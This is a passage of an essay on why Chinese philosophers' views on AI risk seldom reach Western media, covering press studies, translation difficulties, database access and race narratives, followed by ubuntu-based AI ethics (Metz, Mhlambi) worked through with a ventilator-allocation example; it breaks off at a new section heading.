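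Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Frame Analysis of Chinese Science and Technology Coverage in Mainstream American Newspapers*, come closer to asking whether newspapers portray Chinese thinkers as individuals. Writing in Chinese, they analysed 356 reports from 2008 to 2024 in the same two newspapers and the Washington Post. The reports covered nine fields, including clean energy, high-speed rail and space, but not AI. According to the paper's summary table, only 11 reports focused on the people doing the work, though the tables for the separate fields add up to 14. Some of those people were entrepreneurs and astronauts.

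Two of the reports were about Pan Jianwei, the physicist behind much of China's work on quantum communication. Pan insists that his research has nothing to do with politics or the military, and Yang and Zhang object that the reporters kept returning to his possible military links. Reporters should ask such questions of a scientist whose work has obvious military uses. But if coverage of even the best-known scientists focuses on these links, a philosopher with no technology to report on is unlikely to get much space for an argument.

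*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests that American news articles rarely presented AI as a race with China, at least up to 2020. It searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources, found 125,567 that mentioned AI, and checked those for four frames: competition, killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush. Only 2.6% of the AI articles used any of them. Competition was the most common, with 1,702 cases, but about 30% of those came from three press-release distributors, and the frame included rivalry between companies as well as countries.

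The two studies differ so much partly because Xie and Jiang started with articles about China, in which rivalry is an obvious theme. Imbrie and colleagues also searched by computer for terms such as "arms race" and "battle" near a mention of AI, which would miss an article about rivalry that used other words.

The CSET figures also matter for Song's claim because they show that American readers in the nine years studied got very little about the dangers Zhao discusses from anyone, including American philosophers. The researchers counted "existential risk" and "threat to humanity" among the signs of the killer robots frame, along with terms for autonomous weapons. They found 480 cases of that frame, fewer than four in every thousand articles on AI. In articles with any of the four frames, writers most often named political leaders and technology executives, with academics some way behind.

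A fair test of Song's claim would therefore compare how often Chinese and Western thinkers appear in articles on AI. If Chinese philosophers appeared in one article in ten thousand, their rate would be a hundredth of Nick Bostrom's if he appeared in one in a hundred, but half of his if he appeared in one in five thousand.

Software could do much of the counting by searching texts for a list of philosophers' names. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A 'New Arms Race'?*, combined automatic name recognition with manual analysis to study how 3,055 texts about AI from the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, portrayed the rivalry between the United States and China. They found the Washington Post more critical of AI, while the Hong Kong paper tended to present it as a source of economic growth and global influence. Readers of English can thus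 get news of AI from a newspaper in China, but its main theme in those years had little to do with Confucian worries about the family.

### Chinese coverage of Western essays

Western writing about AI risk reaches China quickly. In January 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a long essay on the dangers of powerful AI. A day later AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarized it for Chinese readers. The summary's writer called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although Amodei wants to restrict chip exports to China and describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat.

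This example comes from *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026). Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed Amodei's essay or one of three others. "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner, calls for an American Manhattan Project for AI. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states could deter each other from building superintelligence. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence.

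"AI 2027" and Amodei's essay each drew more than twenty Chinese articles. Aschenbrenner's essay drew thirteen, some published a year late and prompted by his hedge fund's profits, and "Superintelligence Strategy" drew six. Most of the articles got between 1,000 and 100,000 views. Duff estimates that coverage of the two most popular essays probably had over a million readers, and coverage of the other two had hundreds of thousands. Discussions on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, got especially many views, including nearly 280,000 for threads on Amodei's essay.

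Duff classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay. He describes the overall pattern as serious and sympathetic engagement, which is a little more than that figure supports. An editor who translates a dramatic American essay overnight may do so out of sympathy or only to attract readers. Duff's quotations are better evidence of engagement than the percentage. One Zhihu user, for example, compared humanity to people in the back of a car who are discussing dinner while the front has already gone over a cliff.

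These readers often got an incomplete version. Rivalry between the United States and China is central to all four essays, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it, and only 18% did for Amodei's essay. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published an almost complete translation of his essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party. A headhunting firm replaced the Party's name with "large state entities". Because the original essays are freely available in China and some sources discussed the rivalry openly, Duff thinks individual editors probably made most of these choices, out of caution or because their readers care more about technology than geopolitics.

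The cuts matter to anyone who hopes the two countries will understand each other's fears. A Chinese reader could learn a lot from one of these summaries about how AI might escape control without learning that the original author considers the Chinese government one of the main dangers.

American AI news also reaches Chinese readers quickly. The Chinese report that Cowhig translated, on the three Anthropic researchers' warning, appeared on Guangming Online two days after the American outlet Axios broke the story.

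Zhao's ideas have spread much more slowly. Jeff Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, translated the whole of Zhao's 2018 essay on superintelligence into English and devoted an issue of his newsletter to it (*ChinAI Newsletter 14*). The English edition of Zhao's writings on AI is dated 2027. The comparison is uneven, since Amodei runs one of the world's leading AI companies and Zhao is a philosopher. Duff's sources were also mostly technology and finance outlets covering forecasts for the next few years, and they might have ignored an American philosopher too. Nobody has published a matching count of English articles about four prominent Chinese essays on AI risk, though it would be surprising if there were as many as sixty.

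### Song's claim in 2025 and 2026

Song's claim is no longer literally true. Several Chinese philosophers' arguments about AI are available in English, and some appeared in the past year. She is probably still right about large newspapers and broadcasters, though this judgement is based on examples rather than a count.

The clearest counterexample is Bertrand's October 2026 newsletter essay, which presents both Zhao and Liu Yongmou as thinkers with reasons of their own. Liu reverses a common Western fear by arguing that humanity's biggest problem is "the machinization of humans, not the humanization of machines". Bertrand also discusses Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and wants to "set a heart for machines", where "heart" translates *xin*, the heart-mind. Bertrand doesn't expect his readers to know any of this, since he asks whether they have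 heard of Zhao and answers "Probably not".

Chinese philosophers can also write in English themselves. Wong (2026), at the University of Hong Kong, does so in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* He argues that both countries have a strong interest in preventing a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and he proposes joint risk assessments, coordination against malicious users and more academic exchange. An American could have made this argument from shared interests in much the same words, but it still counts against Song, who was writing about Chinese philosophers and not only about Confucian premises. The report on superintelligence by Yang and colleagues at Fudan University also came out in English, in June 2026.

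Other material reaches English through translators with a special interest in China. In November 2026 Cowhig posted an item on Marxist philosophy and the limits of AI, a subject the English version of the Berggruen book left out. The newsletter Pekingnology translated a July 2026 People's Daily interview with Xue Lan, the Tsinghua governance scholar, about AI's challenge to human agency. China Daily had already carried Zeng Yi's warnings about superintelligence, but it is a Chinese state newspaper. Much of this material reaches people who were already looking for it.

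One news search in late 2026 for Zhao's name and AI returned ten items: seven in Chinese, Bertrand's essay and two posts on Cowhig's blog. A single search is weak evidence, since another search engine might have found more, but ten items is very few for someone of Zhao's standing. In September the national newspaper Guangming Daily promoted a long interview in which he said of the AI revolution that this time the wolf really has come.

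Even people who follow Chinese thought closely may know Zhao for something other than his work on AI. The introduction to Sinification's *Sinicising AI*, a translated interview with the political scientist Zheng Yongnian, identifies Zhao by his tianxia theory of international relations. Descriptions of Zhu Songchun also vary by source. CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of an interview, presents him as a strategist who wants China to explore alternatives to large language models. His hope of giving machines a heart is easier to find in Bertrand.

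Scientists and policy scholars seem to get more attention than philosophers. When the American senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on existential risk in April 2026, the Chinese participants were Xue and Zeng. Attention is uneven among scientists too. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* discusses Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo partly because Western media had covered them less than some of their colleagues.

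Larger outlets have instead mostly asked why the Chinese public is so cheerful about AI. A New York Times report from March 2026 also ran in Malaysia as The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026). It opens with the opposite reactions in China and the United States to Seedance 2.0, a Chinese program that generates realistic video. The reporter, Vivian Wang, suggested that the difference may come from how each country has used AI and how its government and industry leaders have talked about it, according to an extract in New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026). Two months later, a New York Times podcast, Douthat's *Why China Isn't Worried A.I. Will Replace Its Workers* (2026), discussed how the two countries' different outlooks are affecting the race for dominance.

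Essayists have used recent history to explain Chinese attitudes to AI. A writer in Asterisk points to the mass layoffs of the 1990s and warns that optimism and fear can look identical from outside. *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists*, in The Ideas Letter, says that older people have gone from ration coupons to livestreaming within a lifetime, and that a country with a slowing economy can't risk falling behind. These are probably better explanations of the public mood than anything in Laozi. But explaining Chinese attitudes doesn't require asking whether any Chinese philosopher's argument is correct.

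Writers who mention the old traditions often use them as another explanation of the mood. An article in Asia Times contrasts Western "paranoia" with a Chinese intellectual tradition that "has long viewed intelligence as a continuum within nature". That makes three schools and more than two thousand years of argument sound like one calm opinion. Readers couldn't guess from it that Zhao thinks building a self-aware machine might end humanity, or that the prospect horrifies the Confucian Gan Chunsong. Big Think does better, because it includes Gai Fei's Daoist case for AI alongside the general talk of tradition. But it cites Song herself to explain why "China does not fear AI".

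Song bears some responsibility for this. In her Noema essay, she names none of the living philosophers who took part in the discussions she describes. She names Confucius, Mencius, Laozi, Zhuangzi, Richard Wilhelm and Thomé Fang, who died in 1977, but refers to the people who debated AI in her own workshops as "many Chinese philosophers" or "some Confucian and Daoist scholars". She summarises their views fairly, but a journalist who wanted to interview one of them could not tell from the essay whom to contact.

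In 2025 the Spanish newspaper El País covered the ideas of Jianwei Xun, a supposed Hong Kong philosopher invented as the author in the *Hypnocracy* hoax, after a speaker at a conference in Cannes introduced his concept of "hypnocracy". Language Log's *Jianwei Xun* recounts how Sabina Minardi, an editor at the Italian magazine L'Espresso, exposed the hoax. ISPR's *Jianwei Xun, the supposed philosopher behind the hypnocracy theory, does not exist* reproduces the biography that the publisher behind the hoax wrote for him, which describes him as a philosopher and media theorist. One hoax is weak evidence about newspapers in general, but in this case a Chinese name did not prevent coverage. However, the book's subtitle named Donald Trump and Elon Musk, and the book did not have to be translated from Chinese.

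## Why does so little of it get through?

Language is the most obvious obstacle for Chinese philosophers, and it limits English-speaking readers more than Chinese ones. In 2017 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told the Atlantic for its article *China's Artificial-Intelligence Boom* that Chinese researchers usually speak English and can use everything published in it, while English speakers are much less likely to have access to Chinese work. After a conference in Barcelona, Ng saw Chinese write-ups of the talks straight away but never found any in English.

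Jeff Ding reached the same conclusion after 48 issues of ChinAI, his newsletter of translations. He wrote that nearly all major Western research is "immediately translated into Chinese, but the reverse is not true" (quoted in The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence*, 2019).

The difference in who can read which language matters most when editors are deciding whether a text is worth reading. An editor in Beijing can skim an American essay to find out. Until recently, an editor in London had to find someone to read a Chinese essay, and perhaps pay for a translation, before judging it.

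Even work from large companies can go unnoticed. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) mentions a 2017 book on AI strategy from Tencent, the company behind WeChat, that analysed ethics, governance and social effects in depth but got relatively little coverage in English. The paper adds that widely reported American figures for Chinese public spending on AI research may be wrong by a factor of ten. If so, reporters are unlikely to be more accurate about Zhao Tingyang's view of self-consciousness.

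### What machine translation has changed

An editor in London can now use a chatbot to translate an essay. According to *AI’s Talent for Translation Lowers Language Barriers*, a 2025 overview, AI translations between some widely used languages are almost as good as professional ones, although people still need to check them.

*Automated evaluation of LLMs for effective machine translation of Mandarin Chinese* (Zhang, Beard and colleagues, 2026) tested Google Translate, GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek on three kinds of Chinese text: news from the Global Times, the classical novel *A Dream of Red Mansions* and Mo Yan's modern novel *Red Sorghum*. Software measured how similar each English translation was to a published human one. The language models did well on the news and less consistently on the novels. All the systems had trouble with classical references, figurative expressions and culture-specific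 terms, which are common in Chinese philosophy.

The test has two weaknesses. The models tested are well behind those of late 2026, and the human translations are an odd standard to judge them by. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that the English *Red Sorghum* omits about 13% of the original, so a machine could be marked down for translating a passage that the human translator left out.

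Small translation errors can also reverse an academic claim. In ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, Ding translated an article by a Chinese translator who had tested the English phrase "limited evidence". Google Translate and ChatGPT both translated it into Chinese as meaning that there was evidence, with some limits. In an academic paper, the phrase usually means that the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. A philosopher's hedges could be mistranslated in the same way from Chinese into English.

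For most modern prose, though, machine translation can now produce a usable English version in a minute, almost for free. If language were the only obstacle, Chinese philosophers should appear often in Western newspapers by now, but they don't. Machine translation helps people who already have a text or know what to ask for, and an editor who has never heard of Zhao has no reason to look for him.

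### One Chinese word, several English claims

Some terms cause trouble however good the translator is, such as *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) separates the two for engineers. A safe system is free from intolerable unintended harm, such as a crash caused by brake failure, while a secure one can resist an attacker, such as a thief trying to unlock a car by radio. The article proposes that Chinese technical writers adopt separate wording in stages.

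The effect is visible in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), which presents excerpts from a Chinese think tank's white paper in English. It describes people in each wave of AI development as "very concerned about the security issues and ethical implications of AI". The white paper then mentions Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Asimov wrote his laws to stop robots from harming people, so "safety issues" would fit the examples better. Readers could easily take "security" to refer to hackers or foreign spies, so someone searching for Chinese views on existential risk might skip the sentence.

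The confusion also arises outside China. German *Sicherheit* covers both safety and security, and English speakers have blurred the distinction too. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, though the two names would usually be translated the same way in Chinese. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) describes the change as a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus.

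Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". This suggests a tool with many uses, whereas "AGI" suggests to many Americans a machine that will change history. A translator who always writes "AGI" can make an official's plan for smarter factories look like an attempt to build superintelligence.

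Philosophical terms are harder still:

- *Ren* can be "humaneness", "benevolence" or "goodness". A benevolent machine might only hand out benefits, but a humane one has to respond properly to the person in front of it.
- *Wu*, in Mencius's advice to be sparing with things, includes animals and plants as well as objects. When Chenyang Li places AI among the "things", an English reader may picture a toaster, although an ox belongs there too. Without tone marks, *wu* can also be a different word, meaning "nothing" or "without", which is central to Daoism.
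- *Tianxia* sounds mystical as "all under heaven" and bureaucratic as "world system". If a translator leaves it in Chinese, readers who have heard of it may think of emperors.

Translators can deal with all of these in a footnote or an extra sentence, but newspapers rarely have room for either, and headlines never do.

### Can foreign readers get the papers?

Anyone who wants the original articles will probably need the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), by far the largest Chinese academic database. Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline* puts its share of all academic literature in Chinese at an estimated 95%.

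On 1 April 2023 the database CNKI suspended foreign users' full-text downloads of dissertations, conference proceedings, patents and statistics. The suspension followed new oversight requirements that China's internet regulator had imposed the month before, according to the Council on East Asian Libraries' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023). Scholars feared that foreign users would lose access to the whole database, Times Higher Education reported in *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’*.

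The regulator's audit did not affect the journals, though CNKI temporarily removed some articles to check their copyright. The University of California regained access to most of the suspended material in March and April 2024, according to California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024). The list of restored databases that the distributor, East View, gave out that April did not include patents, but few philosophers will need them.

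The suspension explains very little of the neglect, because journal articles on AI ethics stayed largely available throughout and Bing Song had made her complaint before the restrictions began. But the suspension may have a lasting effect on how scholars plan their work. Messingschlager (2026) argues in *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies* that access to Chinese sources now depends on permission that the authorities can withdraw at any time. Messingschlager cites a study of Chinese policy documents in which only about 80% of links still worked after two years, and availability differed between documents on national security and those on daily life.

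Talking to the authors can be risky too. China broadened its law against espionage in 2023 and its law on state secrets in 2024, and researchers can't easily tell in advance what will count as sensitive. Messingschlager argues that much of the risk falls on local partners and junior researchers. *Secure Research on and in China* (Batke, Drinhausen and Impiombato, 2026) makes recommendations based on a June 2026 workshop in Berlin, where academics, journalists and other China researchers discussed how to work safely. The risk to a foreigner who interviews a Daoist about immortality is probably small, but a university's lawyers may treat the interview like research on more sensitive subjects.

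### Why a race is easier to report

An editor doesn't have to be prejudiced against Chinese thought to pass over a story about it. Suppose the editor is choosing between two stories about China. In the first, a Chinese company has just released a model that beats an American one on a well-known test. This is a recent event with a clear winner, and a senator will comment on it the same day. In the second, a philosopher in Beijing argues that a self-aware machine would delete its ethical code. There is no new event to report, since the argument was just as good last month, and the reporter will need several paragraphs to explain what is at stake.

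The race story also has wealthy promoters. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post in January 2025 telling Donald Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

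Companies have used the same story against regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in the AI policy proposals it sent to the Trump administration.

Transformer's article draws on a forthcoming paper by critics of the race story, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, lead author of the 2020 study. Transformer's main funder also funded some of the think tanks that the article describes as shaping Joe Biden's policy. But the advertisement, the website and OpenAI's proposals were all public. The article also acknowledges that some people who tell the story believe it and have legitimate concerns. China did announce in 2017 that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and reporters would be failing their readers by ignoring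 the rivalry.

Promotion has since spread to social media. Lorenz (2026) reported in Wired's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* that a nonprofit called Build American AI was funding a campaign to promote AI and stoke fears about China. The nonprofit has links to a political fund financed by executives at OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. The campaign reportedly encouraged influencers to discuss risks to jobs, data privacy and national security (International Business Times, *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*).

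Kerry McInerney, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) that talk of an AI arms race also has a racial history. Americans once feared being overrun by Asian immigrants, and in the 1980s they feared Japanese carmakers. McInerney thinks such talk revives these fears and recasts a contest between governments as a clash of civilisations. One of her examples is a 2019 article by the journalist Craig Smith, who traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and wrote of the "docility" with which Chinese citizens accept controls on their liberties. Another is an American general who said in 2023 that his society had a moral compass because it was Judeo-Christian, and that "Not everybody does".

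McInerney picked out articles that seemed pertinent from daily news alerts in 2022 and 2023. This is a reasonable way to find out what the rhetoric is like, but it can't show how common it is. The Smith example is still telling because it does mention Confucius, as the reason Chinese people obey. A reader who has absorbed that idea won't expect a living Confucian to have objections to AI.

The story of an AI race with China may also have helped some Chinese writing reach English. Governments and foundations pay people to read Chinese documents on AI largely because they see China as a rival. But that money goes mostly on strategies, standards and speeches, and reading Mencius is little help in predicting what the Chinese government will do next year.

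### Reasons for distrust

Some readers who do come across a Chinese scholar's warning will wonder, with reason, whether the Chinese Communist Party wanted them to read it. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's goals for AI seriously constrain Chinese scientists and companies. The regulator that leads on AI standards sits directly under the Party's propaganda department. Open Forum's *‘AI safety’ also means protection from authoritarian abuse* goes further, arguing that the government's definition of AI safety puts the security of the regime above human wellbeing.

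Translation can be a state project. According to an article that Sinocism's *Strengthening Translation Capacity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* presents in Chinese and English, a country's ability to translate is a core measure of its soft power and directly determines how much influence China's account of itself has abroad. Readers might therefore ask why a particular Confucian thinker has been chosen for translation.

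Where Chinese scientists gave their warnings is evidence against the idea that they were trying to trick Americans into slowing down. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* relies mostly on Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. Such speeches would be a poor way to influence Americans. The speakers could still have been following a Party line meant for listeners at home, but that would make the warnings more significant, since the Party would then be telling its own public to worry.

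Suspicion of China can also go beyond the evidence. By 2026 some wealthy American investors were saying that China funds local opposition to data centres. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found that this theory was spreading despite a lack of evidence, although China does have some influence on the wider debate. Transformer reports that conservatives accused Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials after he shared a panel with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026. An American politician might reasonably decide that inviting a Chinese philosopher isn't worth the trouble.

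How much distrust makes sense depends on what the scholar is claiming. If someone at a state university reports that the Chinese public is relaxed about AI, or promises that a tianxia order would be voluntary, readers have to rely partly on that person being free to say otherwise. But anyone can check whether the conclusion of Zhao's argument about self-aware machines follows from its premises, and his employer makes the argument no better or worse. Rejecting every scholar with a state employer would also rule out most of China's best-known philosophers, because the state runs nearly all of the country's leading research universities and the academy where Zhao works.

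Censorship does more damage by removing criticism. A philosopher in Beijing can easily criticise American companies for concentrating power through AI, but takes a risk by writing the same about the Communist Party. A foreign reader who finds no criticism of the Party in a book can't tell whether the author had none to make or left it out.

### The people who choose

Because there are so many obstacles, a few enthusiasts decide much of what gets through. Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend passed him the 2018 essay on superintelligence. When Ding asked a professor of political philosophy about Zhao, she said that he was very influential in China and that she often read him. Ding then shared his translation as a Google Doc and introduced it in his newsletter.

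Ding called the issue "The Bostrom of China?" Nick Bostrom directed the Oxford institute where Ding worked, and most people who followed AI risk knew his name, so the title gave them a reason to open the email. It also encouraged them to see Zhao's ideas as the Chinese version of a debate they already knew.

Ding's summary has a similar effect, since anyone who read only the newsletter would learn Zhao's oddest proposals but not the reasoning behind them. It lists his near-term worries and three things he wants if superintelligence comes: limitless energy, a self-destruct device and an "All-under-heaven" political system. It leaves out both his claim that the danger begins with self-awareness and the standard from the *Book of Changes* by which he judges technology. Ding did tell readers that the whole essay was worth their time, and a summary of that length couldn't include everything. But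 a Google Doc is also easy for philosophers to miss, since they mostly look for new work in journals and books.

Zhao is also an unusual choice for ChinAI. Ding describes its sources as government departments, think tanks, traditional media and "self-media", the Chinese term for independent online accounts. The issues he has featured cover topics such as data property rights, a ranking of language models and the collapse of a self-driving car company, though one dealt with a special issue on AI from the journal Beijing Cultural Review. Ding also lacks the resources of a newspaper, and in 2024 he reported a lull in paid subscriptions.

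Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, serves a more specialised audience. Its *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) leads with a senior official's warning at Davos, company commitments, technical standards and research papers on controlling superhuman AI. The next issue examines a Politburo statement and an essay by the minister of state security. These choices make sense for readers who need to know where Chinese policy is heading, but they also mean that someone could follow the newsletter closely and encounter few Confucian thinkers.

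Noema is the most welcoming of the three to philosophers. But its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, also organised discussions that Song described in her Noema essay, so the essay doesn't show that an outside editor found Chinese philosophy interesting. It was also a survey in Song's own words, whereas Ding's readers could read Zhao's essay itself and disagree with him.

### Perhaps some of it deserves to be ignored

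Editors might explain this more simply by saying that much of this work contains nothing they can use. A legislator can't decide whether to license a model from a principle such as governing without going against nature, and Liu Fenghe's assurance that nothing can destroy Being won't help a safety engineer. The choices that Ding and Concordia AI make fit this explanation, because translators take up documents with clear policy consequences fairly quickly.

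Delays in publishing work in English make the problem worse. Most of the essays in Zhao's English edition were written before ChatGPT was released. They were topical then, but an editor could now fairly call parts of them out of date.

But Tencent's book offered plenty on governance, and it also got little attention in English. Western writers can also become famous for very general ideas. Bostrom's paperclip machine is a thought experiment with no policy attached, yet people who have never read his work can describe it. He wrote in English, ran an institute at Oxford and had readers inside the companies he was writing about. Gai Fei's "digital celestials" are at least as memorable as the paperclips, but hardly anyone outside China has had the chance to read about them.

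## What do traditions from outside China add?

Language is a smaller barrier for African, Thai and Indigenous thinkers, because most of their best-known work on AI is in English. They also pay more attention than the Berggruen philosophers to colonial history, the mines that supply materials for computers, and the scrapyards where old computers are dumped.

### Ubuntu and the rational individual

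The saying behind ubuntu is that a person is a person through other persons. Many philosophers take this to mean that everyone is born human, but becoming a person is an achievement that depends on how one lives with others. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti held that people can fail to become persons. For example, a rich man who lets his neighbours starve is human but lacks ubuntu.

Thaddeus Metz, an American-born philosopher at the University of Pretoria, turned the saying into a moral theory in *Ubuntu as a Moral Theory in South Africa* (2011). He values relationships in which people think of themselves as "we" and share projects, and also care about each other's good and act on it. An anonymous donor cares about others and helps them, but doesn't share projects or a sense of "we" with them. For Metz, acts are wrong when they fail to respect people's capacity for such relationships.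 Even the rich man has that capacity, so he keeps his dignity.

Sabelo Mhlambi, then a researcher at Harvard, uses relational personhood to criticise how engineers think about intelligence. Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) argues that AI development has depended on a Western view that rationality is what makes someone a person. *The Ubuntu Way*, an article on AI in health research, traces that view through Thomas Aquinas and Boethius to Aristotle. In Mhlambi's account, the people who prized reason also decided who had enough of it, and they excluded women and colonised peoples. Machines are now trained on records from the unequal societies that resulted.

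In the abstract of a talk at the University of Toronto, Mhlambi warned that rationality leads to discrimination when it lacks the context that comes from knowing other people. For example, a bank's program might refuse a woman a loan because banks rarely lent to women from her township in the past. The inference may be statistically sound, but nobody involved has met her or asked why banks made so few of those loans.

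The history is easier to accept than the diagnosis. Biased records would produce biased programs whatever engineers believed about personhood, and a statistician can object to the bank's program without appealing to ubuntu. Excluded people have also used the ideal of reason to their advantage. Mary Wollstonecraft argued in 1792 that women should have a proper education because they can reason as men do.

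Mhlambi's argument works better against the idea that intelligence could make a machine a person. If it could, a machine more intelligent than people would have a stronger claim to personhood than a newborn baby. Chenyang Li's proposal to promote capable machines had the same problem. On a relational view, an intellectual ability such as proving theorems brings a machine no closer to being a person.

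Mhlambi expects ubuntu to slow AI development. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* (2020), he says that building AI fairly and by agreement will always take a long time, and he does not object to that. The delay could harm patients who need a better diagnostic tool, but it would be an advantage with systems that nobody yet knows how to control.

### One ventilator and two patients

Metz asks more narrowly what designers should tell a machine to aim at. He treats AI systems as tools, so he holds the people who build or release them responsible for any moral failure. In his chapter of Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), he argues against programming them to maximise utility, meaning the greatest balance of well-being over suffering with everyone counted equally. He appeals to human dignity, the rights of groups, duties to family, and the freedom to sacrifice oneself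 for others.

His examples include cars, weapons and a robot nurse, but all four ideas can be tested on a ventilator shortage. Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and an AI system that decides who gets it. Nomsa, who is 70, would have a 50% chance of surviving on it and, if she survived, would live about ten more years. Daniel, who is 30, would have a 60% chance and about fifty more years. Without it, both will die. If the system uses expected years of life as a stand-in for well-being, it gives Nomsa 5 points and Daniel 30, so Daniel gets the ventilator.

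Dignity rules out some choices that adding up years of life would allow. If Nomsa's organs could save Daniel and another patient, a system that only added up years might recommend killing her. Metz gives the example of a self-driving car that can get two dying passengers to the hospital in time only by running over a pedestrian. He says the car must not do it because the pedestrian has a right to life. But giving Daniel an available ventilator doesn't use Nomsa as a means, so dignity doesn't settle who should have it.

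The family principle doesn't settle who should get the ventilator either. Metz holds that a household robot should by default save its owner's mother before a visitor, even if the visitor is younger and healthier. But a public hospital has no family to favor, and when Metz sets out the attractions of utilitarianism, he says it would be plainly unjust for officials to spend public resources on their own families. His example of a robot nurse, which a doctor has programmed to look after a long-standing patient, is a closer parallel. Metz thinks the robot should not neglect that patient whenever another doctor's patient has marginally greater needs. Nomsa could therefore expect her own nurse to stay with her, but she could hardly claim the ventilator on that ground.

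Group rights matter when a system makes hundreds of decisions. Suppose Nomsa belongs to a small people whose clinics have been bad for generations, so that its members arrive sicker and are less likely to survive. A system that maximises years of life would keep giving ventilators to other patients, and each decision would look neutral. In Metz's much more extreme example, foreign powers enslave a small African people to extract minerals, and so many outsiders benefit that the total benefit outweighs the harm. Metz argues that a people has a right to resist domination however many others benefit from it. A hospital that took group rights seriously would at least check which communities its system was failing, and might reserve some capacity for them.

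Self-sacrifice gives the clearest result. Suppose Daniel asks the hospital to give the ventilator to Nomsa. A strict maximiser would refuse because the exchange loses 25 expected years. Metz thinks people may give up their own welfare for someone else even when the total falls, so the system should let Daniel give up the ventilator. The hospital would also need to make sure that his family had not pressured him.

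If Daniel doesn't step aside, the hospital still needs a rule for choosing between the patients. Metz's principles limit what an allocation system may do, but they don't rank the patients, and they leave room to consider chances of survival. He also sets aside rule-utilitarianism, which judges general rules by their results. A rule-utilitarian could forbid killing patients for their organs because people would otherwise avoid hospitals. Metz's argument is therefore effective against a machine that adds up the consequences of each act, but less effective against a well-designed hospital policy.

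### Trust as a relationship

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, apply ubuntu to the process of building AI systems. They object to frameworks, including the European Union's, that treat trustworthiness as a property engineers can design and auditors can certify. They describe trust as a moral relationship in which people make themselves vulnerable and expect honesty and goodwill in return. A patient who uses a medical AI relies on the developers, the hospital and the regulator behind it. If they have treated her badly before, her distrust is reasonable even when the software passes every test.

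The paper proposes four principles: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity, and "design publicity", which means openly explaining why designers made a system as they did and what values it contains. One of its two illustrations is a system that advises doctors on prescribing antibiotics. Patients, pharmacists and doctors would help decide what the system is for and would together choose its data, including local patterns of drug resistance. Patients could limit later uses of their records without penalty. The same groups would define success, for example as fewer unnecessary prescriptions without longer delays in treatment. If an update made the advice worse, the hospital could return to the last stable version.

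This is much more specific than telling developers to respect community. But it is a scenario rather than a trial, so it doesn't show that patients would trust the system more or that doctors would prescribe better. Participation also takes time, and the people who can attend a workshop may not be those most at risk. Some of the steps, such as rolling back a faulty update, are ordinary good engineering.

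The emphasis on the people behind a system is still useful for AI safety. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from psychology. It argues that words such as "trust" encourage organisations to treat an AI agent's consistent behaviour as evidence of good character, when it may only show that conditions have stayed the same. An organisation that asks who is answerable for the agent is less likely to make that mistake.

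### Suffering, compassion and the makers of AI

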